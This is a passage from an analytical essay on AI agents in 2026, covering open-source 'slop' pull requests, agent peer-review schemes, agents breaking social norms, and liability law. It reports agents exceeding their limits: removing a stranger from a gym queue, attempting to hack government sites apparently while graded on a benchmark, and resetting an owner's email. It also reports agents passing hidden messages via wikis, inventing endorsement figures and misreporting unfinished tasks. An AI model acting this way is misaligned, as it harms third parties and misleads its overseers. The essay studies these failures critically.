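Such rules depend partly on people admitting that they used AI. Almost half of the policies require disclosure, but people often ignore the requirement. Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, searched 10,000 popular projects and found 1,786 pull requests that maintainers had marked as "slop", meaning low-quality AI output. Contributors had disclosed their use of AI in only 14 percent of these. The sample leaves out contributors whose work maintainers liked, who may disclose their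 use more often.

When curl asked people submitting reports to declare whether they had used AI, this worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it, according to the news site LWN. Admitting it could only hurt a report's chances. Perplexity had much the same reason for not identifying its shopping agent to Amazon.

Bans are weak online for the same reason that reputation is fragile, because people can easily create new identities. Reporters whom curl banned could open another account the next day. In Raskin and colleagues' data, most of the 1,074 senders had only one flagged request each, so a ban would usually have come after the maintainers had spent time on that request.

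DataFusion now limits outsiders to three open pull requests each. This stops a single account from sending 12 in an evening, as one did, but it doesn't stop a dozen people from sending one each. Lamb likes the limit mainly because it makes contributors choose which changes matter most. The project also closes neglected requests sooner and asks agents to open requests only under meaningful human oversight, but the total number of requests is still rising.

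Another change at DataFusion restores a little reciprocity. The project used to run automated tests on every request with its own computing allowance, and in the autumn some tests waited more than seven hours to start. It now runs them on the contributor's allowance, which cut the wait on its own system to minutes. The requests still need maintainers' attention, which contributors can't supply.

Stenberg considered charging a fee for vulnerability reports, perhaps with a refund for good ones. He decided against it for now because handling international payments and refunds would create more work, and a fee would deter some people who had found real flaws. The German courts face a similar objection to fees, but they can't close for a month, as curl did in July.

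GitHub now lets projects accept pull requests only from collaborators, people who already have permission to change the project's code. Chiang (2026) argues in *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects* that this reduces the number of pull requests but doesn't solve the problem of trust. In the xz backdoor and Shai-Hulud worm attacks, the malicious software came from accounts that projects already trusted.

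A few projects, including Flue and tldraw, refuse all outside pull requests and have their own agents write the code, according to *PRs NOT Welcome* (MacManus, 2026). This frees maintainers from spending time on a queue of strangers' code, but it also ends the exchange through which strangers could become maintainers by contributing.

All this may be happening in a small minority of projects. In Raskin and colleagues' data, flagged requests rose from 62 in January 2026 to 342 in May and then levelled off. Only 76 of the 10,000 projects had any, and two of those accounted for over 40 percent of the total. But the search counted only requests whose title or label used a term such as "slop" or "AI spam", so it would have missed requests that maintainers closed without comment.

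### Where AI contributions help

In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, Miguel de Icaza (2026) estimates that AI plays some part in about 80 percent of the pull requests he receives for SwiftTerm, the terminal software he maintains. At first he could not use the code because it treated symptoms rather than their causes, but over the past year it has mostly come close to what he needs. Many users who would once have reported a bug and waited until he had a free evening now send a fix.

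At curl, scans with AI tools led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in less than a year, including fixes for perhaps a dozen vulnerabilities. Stenberg says AI reviewers also often find one or two more problems after people have finished checking a complicated change. He still thinks human reviews are much better, because people catch different mistakes and keep the project on course.

These are maintainers' own estimates, and none compares a project that accepts AI-generated code with a similar one that doesn't. They also leave out the work needed to make the code usable. Lamb describes a change that arrived with more than 1,200 lines of code and tests. After he pressed for something easier to check, DataFusion merged a version with 191 lines.

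### How far findings about simple bots apply

Rule-based bots, which are simpler than AI agents and were used by many projects before agents arrived, provide some evidence of how automated participants change a project. *When Bots Join the Team* followed 2,991 GitHub projects for two years before and two years after each adopted its first bot. Most of these bots did routine work. The most common, Dependabot, proposes updates to the outside software that a project uses.

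The researchers expected one of two outcomes. Bots might weaken a project by taking away the chores through which people get to know one another, or they might give people a dependable colleague to organise their work around. To find out, they compared the year before adoption with the year after:

- The overlap between the people active in one month and those active in nearby months rose from about 22 to 40 percent. This measure excludes the bots themselves.
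- Conflict fell by almost two thirds. The researchers counted chains of edits in which contributors rewrote lines that someone else had recently changed, and adjusted for the number of active people.
- Projects became less similar to others in the same programming language, although part of this measure counts the bots' own activity.

Much of the change came in the month of adoption, when conflict fell by 18 percent. Projects with more bot activity also had less conflict, but this link disappeared once the researchers accounted for how regularly the same people took part and how much they specialised. They infer that bots may reduce conflict by changing how people work together, rather than simply by doing routine tasks.

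The study had no comparison group of projects without bots, so it can't show that the bots caused any of this. Conflict had been rising until the month of adoption, so maintainers may have turned to a bot just as conflict peaked and was about to fall anyway. The researchers answer that conflict then fell below its earlier level and stayed there, but they can't rule out the effect of some other reform in the same month. They also cite a more rigorous study of code-review bots, which found that people communicated less on pull requests after a project adopted a bot.

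The researchers say that extending their findings to AI agents is conjecture. They suspect that an automated participant's contribution depends less on its intelligence than on whether it has a stable name, addresses particular people and builds on other bots' work. MJ Rathbun complicates this idea because it had a name and addressed Shambaugh personally, but the result was a public quarrel.

One case can't refute a pattern across thousands of projects, but this one differs from them in two ways. Their maintainers chose their bots and knew what the bots would do, while nobody at Matplotlib had invited MJ Rathbun or could have predicted its blog post. The findings are therefore more likely to apply to an agent that maintainers install for a narrow job, such as sorting bug reports, than to one that a stranger sends. Even an invited agent may be harder to organise work around than Dependabot,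 because it does not follow a fixed script.

### A journal where agents must review to publish

Scientific journals rely on a weaker version of the same bargain. Every paper needs reviewers, but universities reward scientists much more for publishing than for reviewing. Törnberg argues that professional norms and the effort of doing research kept this system going, and that neither restrains agents. In November 2026 he proposed seven principles for institutions made up of AI agents, using scientific publishing as his main example.

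| Principle | What it would mean for a journal |
|---|---|
| Reciprocal contributions | Those who submit papers must also review them |
| Accountable authority | Editors' powers depend on their record, and authors can appeal |
| Separate functions | Reviewers judge soundness; importance affects only how much attention a paper gets |
| Independent perspectives | Reviewers come from different operators and, where possible, use different AI models |
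| Criticism and correction | Replications and challenges earn rewards, and papers' standing can change |
| Human direction | People set research goals and acceptable risks, and agents choose the methods |
| Adaptation | People test the rules by experiment and revise them |

Törnberg calls his version of reciprocity "evaluate-to-publish". Operators, the people or organisations that run the agents, earn credits when their agents provide adequate reviews or editorial decisions. Submitting a paper uses credits in proportion to the evaluation it needs. If a paper needs three reviews and each review earns one credit, an operator whose agents submit 100 papers has to supply 300 reviews. In the formula above, this sets r equal to h, so the supply of reviews grows with the number of submissions. Operators are accountable for their agents, so they could not cancel obligations by replacing an agent.

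Törnberg worries that credits would encourage shallow reviews. An agent could produce 300 courteous reports in an afternoon without finding an error. He suggests that reviewers should also review the reviews. If a journal checked one review in five, then one in five of those checks, and so on, the total work would rise by about a quarter, assuming a check takes as long as a review. That seems a reasonable amount of extra work, but only if the checkers are more careful than the reviewers they check.

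He also expects collusion, for instance between two operators whose agents approve each other's papers. Choosing reviewers from different operators would make this harder, but the journal would have to know that two operators were not one person using different names. Even honest reviewers may share a blind spot if they run on the same model, so three favourable reviews may provide little more evidence than one.

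Credits could also keep newcomers out, since they start with none. A journal could give every new operator a few free credits, but then someone who had run out could register again under another name. Making registration expensive would prevent that, but it would again make it hard for newcomers to join.

The scheme would be harder to use for software because reviewers need to know the particular project. Lamb says DataFusion lacks people who understand the system, and a stranger's agent could not repay their time by reviewing other strangers' code. He already sees maintainers approve changes apparently just because a coding agent approved them, and he thinks code quality has suffered.

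The evaluate-to-publish proposal still needs testing. Törnberg has built MoltJournal, a not-for-profit journal for research agents that puts five of his principles into practice, including the credits. He declares the journal as a competing interest and reports no results from it. He proposes experiments in which groups of agents with the same models and tasks work under different rules. One group might have to review papers to publish its own, while another reviews voluntarily. Researchers could slip papers with known errors into both groups and count how many the reviewers catch.

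## Unwritten norms that agents break while doing their tasks

Törnberg's credit scheme would make a rule out of the unwritten expectation that people who publish papers also review them. Most expectations about work never become rules, because there are too many of them and people seldom think of one until somebody breaks it. Nobody who sends an assistant to book a restaurant table adds that the assistant shouldn't cancel another diner's booking to get it. In 2026, agents on ordinary errands did roughly this kind of thing, once at the expense of a stranger waiting for a pilates class.

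### Why instructions leave gaps

Economists call a contract incomplete if it doesn't specify what should happen in some situation that may arise. Nearly all contracts are incomplete, including employment contracts. A couple who hire a builder may specify the tiles, the price and the finishing date, but they assume he knows not to borrow the neighbours' ladder without asking. If the work ends in a dispute, a court can read ordinary standards of workmanship into the contract.

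*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applies this idea to AI. Developers train a system by rewarding some behaviour, and the reward, like a contract, unavoidably leaves out things the developer cares about. Contracts between people still work because culture and law supply implied terms. Culture and law can fill the gaps in a reward only if the AI system can draw on them. The paper therefore proposes research on building AI that can connect a short agreement to its full context the way people do.

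An agent doing a task works under two incomplete contracts: the reward that shaped the model during training and the user's instruction. A gap in the instruction does no harm if training has taught the model how people normally fill it. But if training rewarded only results, the agent may fill the gap with whatever produces the result.

Small errors about what a person wants can matter a great deal. Hadfield and Koh describe a theoretical model of matchmaking in which an "AI clone" looks for a partner on someone's behalf. The clone can search an unlimited number of candidates but represents its person slightly inaccurately. If enough characteristics matter, the person does better by meeting just two people than by relying on the clone. Booking a gym class involves fewer considerations than choosing a partner, but still more than anyone would put in a message.

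### Ignorance, override and missing norms

An agent may break a norm because it doesn't know about it. This is most likely with local habits, such as when an office always phones one touchy client instead of emailing. A new employee would make the same mistake, and telling either of them once should be enough.

In other cases the agent could state the norm if asked, but breaks it to get the task done. A reminder may not help much, since the agent already knows the norm. The agent that attacked a Matplotlib maintainer in a blog post could presumably have explained why contributors shouldn't do that.

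Sometimes no norm exists yet. Suppose an agent joins the waiting lists of 30 restaurants for the same evening and leaves 29 of them at the last minute. Ordinary manners about cancelling cover this only loosely, because hardly anyone had the patience to do it before. People may take years to settle how many lists are acceptable, and until they do, the agent can't look up the answer.

### The gym waiting list

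Andrew Bird, a Melbourne resident who runs an AI document company, wanted a place in a pilates class that was often full. He gave the task to an agent running on OpenClaw and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which had already handled his email, calendar and restaurant bookings, according to SigmaLive's *AI agent hacks gym to secure pilates class spot*, a repost of a BBC report. The AI Incident Database's entry *Andrew Bird* dates the episode to 30 April 2026, but it became widely known only on 10 August, when ABC News in Australia reported it.

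The agent found a flaw in the gym's booking software and reserved classes months further ahead than the gym normally allowed. Bird was fourth on the waiting list for a class later that week and asked whether the agent could move him to the top. It replied that it had removed the person in first place while testing whether the software would allow it, so Bird was now third. He asked it to undo the removal. "Bad news – I can't add them back," the agent answered, according to TechSpot's *An AI agent was asked to book a gym class* (2026). Bird then had it write a security report and alert the gym's owners.

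A human assistant would probably have phoned the gym, asked whether anything could be done, and told Bird that he was still fourth. Most assistants would have left the list alone even if they could have changed it at the reception desk, because they would have understood that Bird was asking what could be done fairly. The agent seems to have thought he was asking what the software would allow, and it tested the software to find out.

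Bird contributed to the misunderstanding. When he asked about the waiting list, he already knew that the agent had got past the limit on early bookings. A human assistant whose employer accepted one shortcut and then asked for another favour might also have concluded that the employer didn't mind shortcuts.

The agent probably knew that nobody should cancel a stranger's place in a queue, but it didn't apply that knowledge. The norm is far older than software, and Claude, having learned from so much human writing, could surely have explained it. That makes this a case of override, although the word may suggest more deliberation than took place. The agent described the cancellation as a test, and nothing in its message suggests that it weighed the stranger's interests against Bird's. A longer list of norms probably wouldn't have helped, but a pause before touching anyone else's booking would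 have.

The Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber-security agency, used the episode as a warning and called the behaviour specification gaming, in which an agent finds a shortcut that technically achieves the objective but conflicts with the user's intention (ASD, 2026). The term fits the cancellation, which Bird tried to undo, better than the early bookings, which there is no sign that Bird minded. The early bookings gave the gym and its other members grounds for complaint, but the definition covers only conflicts with the user's intention.

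The evidence for this episode is thin, consisting mainly of Bird's account and the agent's own messages. An agent can report that a cancellation worked when it didn't. Bird has since deleted his blog post about it and declined a BBC interview.

### Agents on government websites

The research organisation Transluce found better records of similar behaviour in the public logs of web services that agents had used. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to break into three providers of public data in May and June 2026: the University of New Mexico's digital library, the statistics site Data USA and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. The agents were looking up facts and turned to attacks when ordinary methods failed. Cable and colleagues linked the Data USA and Australian attempts to a group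 of agents that OpenAI has confirmed as its own.

A week later, on 30 September, the same team published *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026). On 17 June agents had made more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education site, including one crude attempt at hacking, which failed. The requests matched a question in DeepSearchQA, a Google test of how well AI finds information online. The question was which of four southern states had the most school counsellors per pupil reported as a victim of race-related harassment or bullying in 2017–18. The department told reporters it had seen no impact on its services.

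Library and Archives Canada received 899 requests related to divorce records from 1905 to 1911. Thirteen were attempted attacks, all apparently unsuccessful. Cable and colleagues do not confidently attribute these to OpenAI, though the tactics were similar.

Agents used the sites of the White House, the Justice Department, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and several states in ways the sites' owners hadn't intended, and sometimes broke explicit usage policies, but most of this activity was not hacking. Cable and colleagues found no case in the North American data of an agent obtaining information that wasn't already public. OpenAI's own review reached a similar conclusion about two SEC sites and Census Bureau data, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data* (2026).

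However, an attack can succeed without leaving a trace in public logs. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said in September that an OpenAI agent had reached restricted files linked to a Medicare statistics portal in June (Kanchwala, 2026, *OpenAI Breached Australia's Government Health Portal, PM Albanese Calls It 'Unacceptable'*). OpenAI said the exposure involved aggregate data and file names, not patient records. Albanese likewise said he believed no personal information had been accessed at that stage (SBS News, 2026, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*). He also criticised OpenAI for taking about three months to inform the government, which it did on 10 September (ABC News, *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese*).

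The match with a test question suggests that these agents were being graded on whether they found the right answer, not working for customers. Such a grade is an incomplete contract of the kind Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe. A human researcher who couldn't get the figure would email the department or admit they couldn't get it. If the grade depended only on the answer, the agents would have received no credit for admitting that.

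Trying to break into a website is an override, since any current model can explain that people shouldn't do it. The number of requests is harder to classify. A site can publish a limit, but many have never needed one because a person would tire long before making 200,000 requests. Where a site had no limit, the agents may not have broken any norm that anyone had thought of, even if most people would call their behaviour inconsiderate once they heard about it.

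OpenAI acknowledged in early September that its agents had also used wikis as message boards, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026). More than ten other sites turned out to have carried unauthorised messages between agents. Reuters' *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known* (2026) points out that this was not hacking. Anyone could edit the wikis, so almost their only protection was a shared understanding that people would write things readers wanted.

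### Agents that run for weeks

Longer assignments give an agent more chances to make mistakes, and give those mistakes time to grow. The AI Village, a project of the research initiative AI Digest, gives agents computers, email and a group chat, and sets them goals that last one to three weeks. Kozobarich, who followed the project as an outside observer, reports in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that it began with four agents working two hours a day and now has 27 working eight hours a day.

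For one goal, reducing global poverty, the agents built an online tool for checking whether people qualified for benefits and offered it to charities. Heifer International sent a polite, probably automated refusal. The agents treated the refusal as proof that the tool was useful and noted in their memory to mention the reply in future messages. By the end, they were telling outsiders that Heifer's teams were using the tool to check more than 100 million people and had cut screening time by 90 percent.

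Much of this could have happened without any agent intending to deceive. The agents can't keep everything they have read, so they summarise it, and a summary may preserve a conclusion but lose the reasons to doubt it. An agent that later reads that Heifer endorsed the tool can try to follow the norm against false endorsements and still send one, because it has the facts wrong. A stronger commitment to the norm wouldn't help, though keeping Heifer's actual email next to the claim might. Summarising doesn't explain the figures of 100 million and 90 percent, however, which some agent must have invented.

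The agents also have trouble judging how much work is enough. When they were asked to think of uses for a tool that lets them call on humans to do physical tasks, they took five minutes to expand a scavenger hunt into a worldwide one with buried time capsules, environmental sensors and an analytics dashboard. Each addition made some sense given the one before. At other times agents stopped too early, and the project had to add automatic reminders for idle ones. An employee with a vague assignment can usually tell from a manager's reaction when to stop, but the agents mostly had enthusiastic reactions from one another to go by.

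In February 2026, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues tested agents under more hostile conditions for *Agents of Chaos*. They invited 20 AI researchers to spend two weeks trying to make OpenClaw agents misbehave. The agents had email accounts, lasting memory and wide control over their own machines, and outsiders could message them directly, which OpenClaw's security advice warns against. The paper describes 11 cases, in which agents obeyed strangers, disclosed sensitive information and reported tasks as finished when they weren't.

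A researcher asked Ash, an agent that belonged to someone else, to keep a made-up password secret. After Ash revealed that a secret existed, though not what it was, the researcher pressed it to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting a single email, so it eventually proposed resetting its whole email account, and did so after asking the researcher twice to confirm. It lost access to its mail, and the secret may not have been erased. Ash followed a decent norm by keeping its promise to a stranger, but it did so by destroying something that belonged to its owner.

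Ordinary instructions also caused trouble. An agent told to check its email and "respond when appropriate" answered the same messages repeatedly, because nobody had said when to stop. Few people would think to tell a human assistant not to answer a letter twice, but the researchers needed several days of corrections to get the agent to handle this correctly.

### Written rules, better judgment or asking first

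Explicit rules are the easiest remedy to try. A gym could add to its terms that members' software must not cancel other people's places. But somebody has to think of the rule beforehand, and this one is obvious mainly because of what happened to the pilates class. Agents may also disobey written rules, as some in Transluce's records did with rules that sites had already published.

Rules work better when software enforces them. If the gym's system had let members cancel only their own bookings, the agent's judgment wouldn't have mattered. A flaw like this can remain harmless for years if only a skilled and inconsiderate member would exploit it. Agents give every member that skill, so a site can no longer rely on members not knowing how. ASD advises organisations to look for such weaknesses, since agents may exploit them at speed and scale.

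Software can't recognise every breach. No access control would have stopped the false claims about Heifer. Simple prohibitions also block harmless conduct. The AI Village's rules against contacting strangers uninvited spared people some unwanted email but also hampered the agents' fundraising for Doctors Without Borders.

Training agents in judgment, the approach closest to what Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose, could cover situations that no rule anticipates. But developers would find it hard to tell whether the training had worked, because a model may describe a norm perfectly in a test and then ignore it during a task. Building agents to obey the law is a narrower aim. It would rule out attacks on websites, but it wouldn't cover most manners, because the law doesn't require them.

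Training can also make agents more likely to break norms. The earliest activity that Cable and colleagues found dates from November 2025, when agents may only have been looking things up. By March 2026 they were finding ways around limits on their access, and by May and June they were attacking sites. Cable and colleagues say this sequence is consistent with agents having learned the behavior over one or more training runs, but doesn't prove it. The November evidence is weaker than the rest and may concern different agents.

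Developers can't simply train persistence away, because it is much of what makes agents useful. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) contrasts the gym case with a major advance that Claude made on a 167-year-old mathematical problem after 650 failed ideas. A good agent would keep going when an idea fails but stop when the next step would make someone else worse off, while an agent that cares only about the goal would treat both situations as obstacles.

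Asking the principal first is ASD's main advice to individuals, especially where an agent may affect other users. Let p be the chance that the agent is about to do something it shouldn't, L the harm if it goes ahead, and c the cost of interrupting the principal. The agent should ask when

pL > c.

It is hard to decide whose harm counts towards L. Removing the stranger did Bird no harm and moved him up a place, so if L covers only the principal's losses, it is zero and the agent has no reason to ask. To have a reason, the agent must also count the stranger's lost class. The norm about queues mostly requires this same consideration of other people's losses, so asking first still depends on some judgment.

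Agents could follow a cruder test and ask the user before any step that affects someone else and that they can't be sure of undoing. Suppose an errand takes 100 steps and each question takes the user 30 seconds to answer. Approving every step would take 50 minutes, longer than doing the errand by hand. If only two steps meet the test, approving them takes one minute. The test requires no knowledge of queues, and it would have made the agent ask before the cancellation at the gym.

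Asking can fail when an agent asks the wrong person. Ash asked twice before resetting its email, but it asked the researcher, not its owner. Agents may also ignore the answer. When humans told the AI Village's agents that a document they had spent all day looking for did not exist, the agents decided that the humans were gaslighting them.

Agents can also ask too many questions. Most of the agents in Shapira and colleagues' study readily asked for detailed instructions, even when their owners had told them to act alone. Shapira and colleagues think the agents couldn't reliably tell when a task was beyond them and should be handed back.

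Even when an agent asks its user a question at the right moment, this protects the user better than it protects anyone else. Bird would presumably have refused to let the agent remove a stranger, but another user might have agreed. Only the gym's software or the agent's own refusal could then have protected the stranger. This is a good reason for sites to enforce rules in software wherever they can define the harm exactly, and for agents to ask about the rest. Questions are little use when nobody is supervising the agent, as was apparently the case on the government sites. Limiting requests would help more, as would grading an attempted attack as a failure.

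### Whether agents behave worse than people

Reported incidents are a biased sample, because an agent that finds a class full and says so doesn't make the news. If each of Muse's roughly 2.5 million daily users gave it one task a day and it took a harmful shortcut once in 100,000 tasks, there would be about 25 such shortcuts every day. A few notorious cases in a year could occur even if the rate were much lower than that.

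They are also compatible with a worse one, because many victims would never find out. The person at the top of the gym's waiting list may have blamed a technical fault. Transluce came across its evidence months later, in logs that happened to be public, and Australia learned of the Medicare breach from the company whose agent was responsible.

People break these norms too when they jump queues, exaggerate endorsements or copy websites that ask them not to. Kozobarich notes that human organisations also produce busywork. Bird's agent was more candid than most queue-jumpers because it told him at once what it had done, which gave him a chance to put it right. But agents can't be relied on to be candid. *Agents of Chaos* describes agents that reported work as finished when it wasn't.

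Incident reports can't show whether agents break norms more often than people do, because they leave out the tasks that went well. *Agents of Chaos* can't either, because Shapira and colleagues were testing which failures were possible, not how common they were. The 13 attacks among 899 requests in Canada are 1.4 percent of the total, but a single task can involve hundreds of requests, and Cable and colleagues selected these records because they looked suspicious.

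A fairer test would give agents and human assistants the same errands, each with a shortcut that would harm somebody else, and count how often each group took it. Some participants could also see a written policy against the shortcut, and others could be allowed to ask first, which would show how much each remedy helps. The results would need regular updating as developers release new models, and Anthropic has already released several since the one Bird used.

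Even if agents broke norms only as often as people do, they would not be equivalent to people, because blame and embarrassment keep norms in place. A human assistant who had taken a stranger's place would have to face the gym's staff the following week. Bird could be embarrassed on his agent's behalf, but he had not chosen what it did, and he told ABC News, "I didn't beat myself up about it."

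## Who is responsible for an agent's work

The person Andrew Bird's agent removed from the gym's waiting list might have wanted to know who was responsible. That could mean who caused the removal, who deserves blame for it, or who should have to make up for it.

Causing a harm takes very little. Bird helped cause the removal by asking whether the agent could move him up. Anthropic, the developers of OpenClaw and whoever wrote the gym's faulty booking software also helped cause it. Blame requires more, such as carelessness or a bad motive. Someone who deserves no blame can still have a duty to pay. When a delivery driver carelessly hits a parked car, the driver is at fault, but their employer usually has to pay for the repair.

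### How the law treats human workers

Under vicarious liability, courts make employers pay for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer chose and supervised them carefully. The usual justification is that the employer profits from the work, can insure against accidents and can retrain or dismiss careless staff. An employer generally doesn't have to pay if an employee crashes the company van on a private trip. A household that hires an independent plumber generally isn't liable for the plumber's driving either.

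Many workers also owe duties to the person they work for. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the standard summary of US agency law, covers people who agree to act on behalf of someone else, the principal, and under the principal's control. They must take reasonable care, follow lawful instructions and pass on facts the principal would want to know. A duty of loyalty forbids them to make a secret profit, help the other side of a deal, compete with the principal or exploit the principal's confidential information.

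None of this applies directly to software. The *Restatement* treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it, much as the Ninth Circuit treated Comet's Assistant as a tool. Vicarious liability doesn't apply either, because it requires a worker who has committed a wrong, and in law a program isn't capable of committing one.

Some scholars would extend agency law to the more autonomous AI agents. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman thinks this would help least in the hardest cases, where an AI agent has gone beyond its user's control, because a principal usually isn't liable for what an agent does outside its authority.

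### Hidden information, discretion and loyalty

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt 2026, Notre Dame Law Review) uses agency law and the economics of delegation to identify what can go wrong with AI agents. Kolt finds that people who delegate to AI agents face several of the same problems as people who delegate to human ones, but he does not argue that courts should apply existing agency law to AI agents unchanged.

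One problem is hidden information. An employer knows less than a job candidate about what the candidate can do, and may later struggle to tell whether the work was any good. Someone who gives a general-purpose assistant a specialised task is in the same position. A human bookkeeper who discovers her own mistake has to tell her employer. That duty is hard to apply to an AI agent, because researchers can't reliably establish what a model knows.

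An employer can, however, test an agent more thoroughly than a job candidate. A firm can have an agent process 1,000 trial invoices in an afternoon, which it could not ask of a bookkeeper before her first day. The results are much less informative about situations that nobody thought to include in the test.

Discretion is another problem. Agency law expects a human agent to interpret incomplete instructions reasonably and sometimes to ask. Kolt suggests training AI agents to be uncertain about what their principals want, so that they ask more often. His main example is the instruction to make $1 million on a retail platform, though arguably few people delegate anything so open-ended. An agent that may bill only for jobs marked as finished has hardly any discretion, but somebody still has to decide which jobs count as finished, and an agent with a very narrow task saves its user less work.

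Loyalty is a different problem with AI agents than with human ones. Kolt finds only limited, though growing, evidence that AI agents pursue interests of their own. He is more immediately concerned that they may serve the company that built them, for instance by using a customer's confidential information for marketing or to train new models. He considers a presumption of disloyalty, which would require an agent to show how its actions benefit the user. Lawmakers could also put a duty of loyalty on the company, as Senator Warner's bill would by forbidding self-dealing.

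Perfect loyalty to the user would not have helped the person at the top of the gym's waiting list. Kolt recognises this and wants agents to consider other people's interests too. That makes loyalty harder to define, because an agent may then sometimes put strangers ahead of its user. He leaves open how agents should weigh other people's interests against the user's.

### Incentives, monitoring and enforcement

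Employers deal with these problems by rewarding good work, watching what staff do and punishing misconduct. Kolt doubts that any of these methods will transfer easily to AI agents.

A bonus motivates a salesperson who wants money, but an agent cares about money only if its training made it care. An agent that valued its own wealth would have a conflict of interest with its user, which the duty of loyalty exists to prevent. Kolt adds that many failures come from incompetence, which a bonus wouldn't fix.

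Developers may not need bonuses, however, because they can shape an agent's goals directly. Hadfield and Koh point out that most people dislike work, whereas designers could in principle give agents goals that rule out shirking, so employers would not need to monitor for it. They also warn that nobody can be sure what a trained agent is optimising. Agents that do not shirk can still do harm, as those that attacked government websites did.

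Monitoring agents is difficult because they can work faster than people can follow and may do things no supervisor would think to look for. A second AI agent could keep up, but it might share the first one's weaknesses.

Yet an agent can be easier to monitor than a person. Its logs can show every file it opened and every message it sent, whereas an employer has no such record of a bookkeeper's afternoon. Kolt accepts this and adds that developers can often read an agent's intermediate reasoning, although that text may be too long to follow and may not reflect how the model reached its decision. Logs are better for finding out what happened than for stopping it in time, but they are still a great help to a court deciding who should pay.

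Enforcement against the agent itself achieves little because it has no savings to lose and may be indifferent to its reputation. Switching it off may also be expensive for a firm that depends on it. But a developer can correct every copy of a model it controls by retraining or withdrawing the model, while dismissing one dishonest bookkeeper does nothing about the others. The law can give the developer a reason to do this by making it pay for harm. Kolt favours liability for the people and companies behind agents, both to compensate victims and to encourage care. He also asks which of them should be liable, in what circumstances, and how careful they should have to be.

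### A false invoice

Suppose a self-employed plumber pays a software firm €30 a month for a bookkeeping agent, which runs on another company's model. The agent mistakes a quote for a finished job and bills a property company €5,000 for a boiler the plumber never fitted. The property company pays the bill. It discovers the error two months later, after spending another €1,000 on bank charges and an accountant.

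The property company paid the €5,000 by mistake, so the plumber will generally have to return it whether or not he did anything wrong. This is unlikely to be fraud, because fraud requires someone who knew the invoice was false or didn't care whether it was, and no person had read this one. The dispute is about the other €1,000.

Under negligence, a party pays if it failed to take reasonable care and the failure caused the loss. A well-known American test, from the 1947 case *United States v. Carroll Towing*, treats skipping a precaution as careless when

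B < PL,

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the harm. Suppose the agent sends one false invoice in every 1,000, and each costs a customer €1,000 on top of the refund. The expected harm is then €1 per invoice.

The software firm could automatically compare each invoice with the plumber's list of finished jobs. If this check costs 5 cents per invoice and stops nine false invoices in ten, it prevents 90 cents of expected harm per invoice, so a firm that leaves it out is negligent. Only 10 cents of expected harm then remains, and reading an invoice takes the plumber about 50 cents' worth of time, so he isn't careless if he skips it. He probably would be if he knew there was no check.

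A claim against the model's developer is harder. The developer never saw the job list, and the property company would have to identify a reasonable step the developer failed to take, such as warning customers about a known fault.

A negligence claim might fail even when the carelessness is clear, because courts in many countries restrict such claims for purely financial losses. The plumber is the easiest person to sue, since the invoice went out in his name. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation after its website chatbot misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

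Strict liability makes a party pay for the harm it causes, however careful it was. If it applied to the software firm, the firm would still add the 5-cent check, and it would also pay for the false invoices that got through, a loss that customers bear under negligence. The firm would recover much of that cost through its prices, and it would have a reason to look for improvements that no court would have thought to require.

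Strict liability for the plumber would make him read his invoices or look for a supplier that checks them, if he could tell which suppliers do. Strict liability for the developer would encourage it to improve the model for thousands of businesses at once, but might also lead it to prohibit using the model for bookkeeping. Existing product liability law is unlikely to help the property company. The European Union's 2024 directive counts software as a product but does not cover purely financial losses.

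Under an employer-style rule, a court would ask whether a human bookkeeper who did the same thing would have been careless. Billing a quotation as a finished job would be careless, so the property company would win without having to show what went wrong inside the software. It would still have to establish who the employer was. When one business lends a worker to another, courts often look at who had the right to control how the worker did the job. The plumber decided which jobs to take, but the software firm wrote the agent's standing instructions and could change them at any time. That suggests the firm was the employer for a bookkeeping mistake, though if the plumber had told the agent to bill early, that would suggest he was. The developer is more like the college that trained the bookkeeper, and would normally pay nothing.

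| Rule | Plumber | Software firm | Model developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Reads invoices if he knows nobody else checks them | Adds the cheap check and may stop there | Fixes or discloses known faults |
| Strict liability for the plumber | Reads invoices or changes supplier | Adds the check if customers ask for it | Little direct reason to change |
| Strict liability for the firm | Has less reason to be careful | Adds the check, seeks further improvements and raises prices | Comes under pressure from the firm |
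| Strict liability for the developer | Has less reason to be careful | May leave out the check | Improves the model, raises prices or bans risky uses |
| Employer-style liability for the firm | Takes care over his own instructions | Prevents mistakes that a careful person would avoid | Comes under pressure from the firm |

Contracts can move the loss again. The firm's terms may require the plumber to reimburse it, or limit what he can claim to a few months' fees. Those terms don't bind the property company, which never agreed to them. If the firm is a start-up with no money, winning a lawsuit against it may be worthless, which is a reason to make such firms carry insurance.

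Employer-style liability for the software firm seems the best of these rules for this case, because the firm can prevent the mistake most cheaply and probably holds the logs. The rule would work less well for Bird, who used free software to run his agent, because no firm had hired the agent out to him. He would be the closest thing to an employer, though he had far less control over how the agent worked than the plumber's supplier has.

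### Calling an agent an employee

A court might reduce the property company's compensation because someone there approved €5,000 for a boiler that nobody at the company had seen. Some firms now have agents do part of the checking before a payment, and a manager signs off the result. *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent called Heath Ledger, which compares invoices with purchase orders and recommends whether to pay, but can't release the money itself. The researchers tested whether calling such a system an employee affects how well managers check its work.

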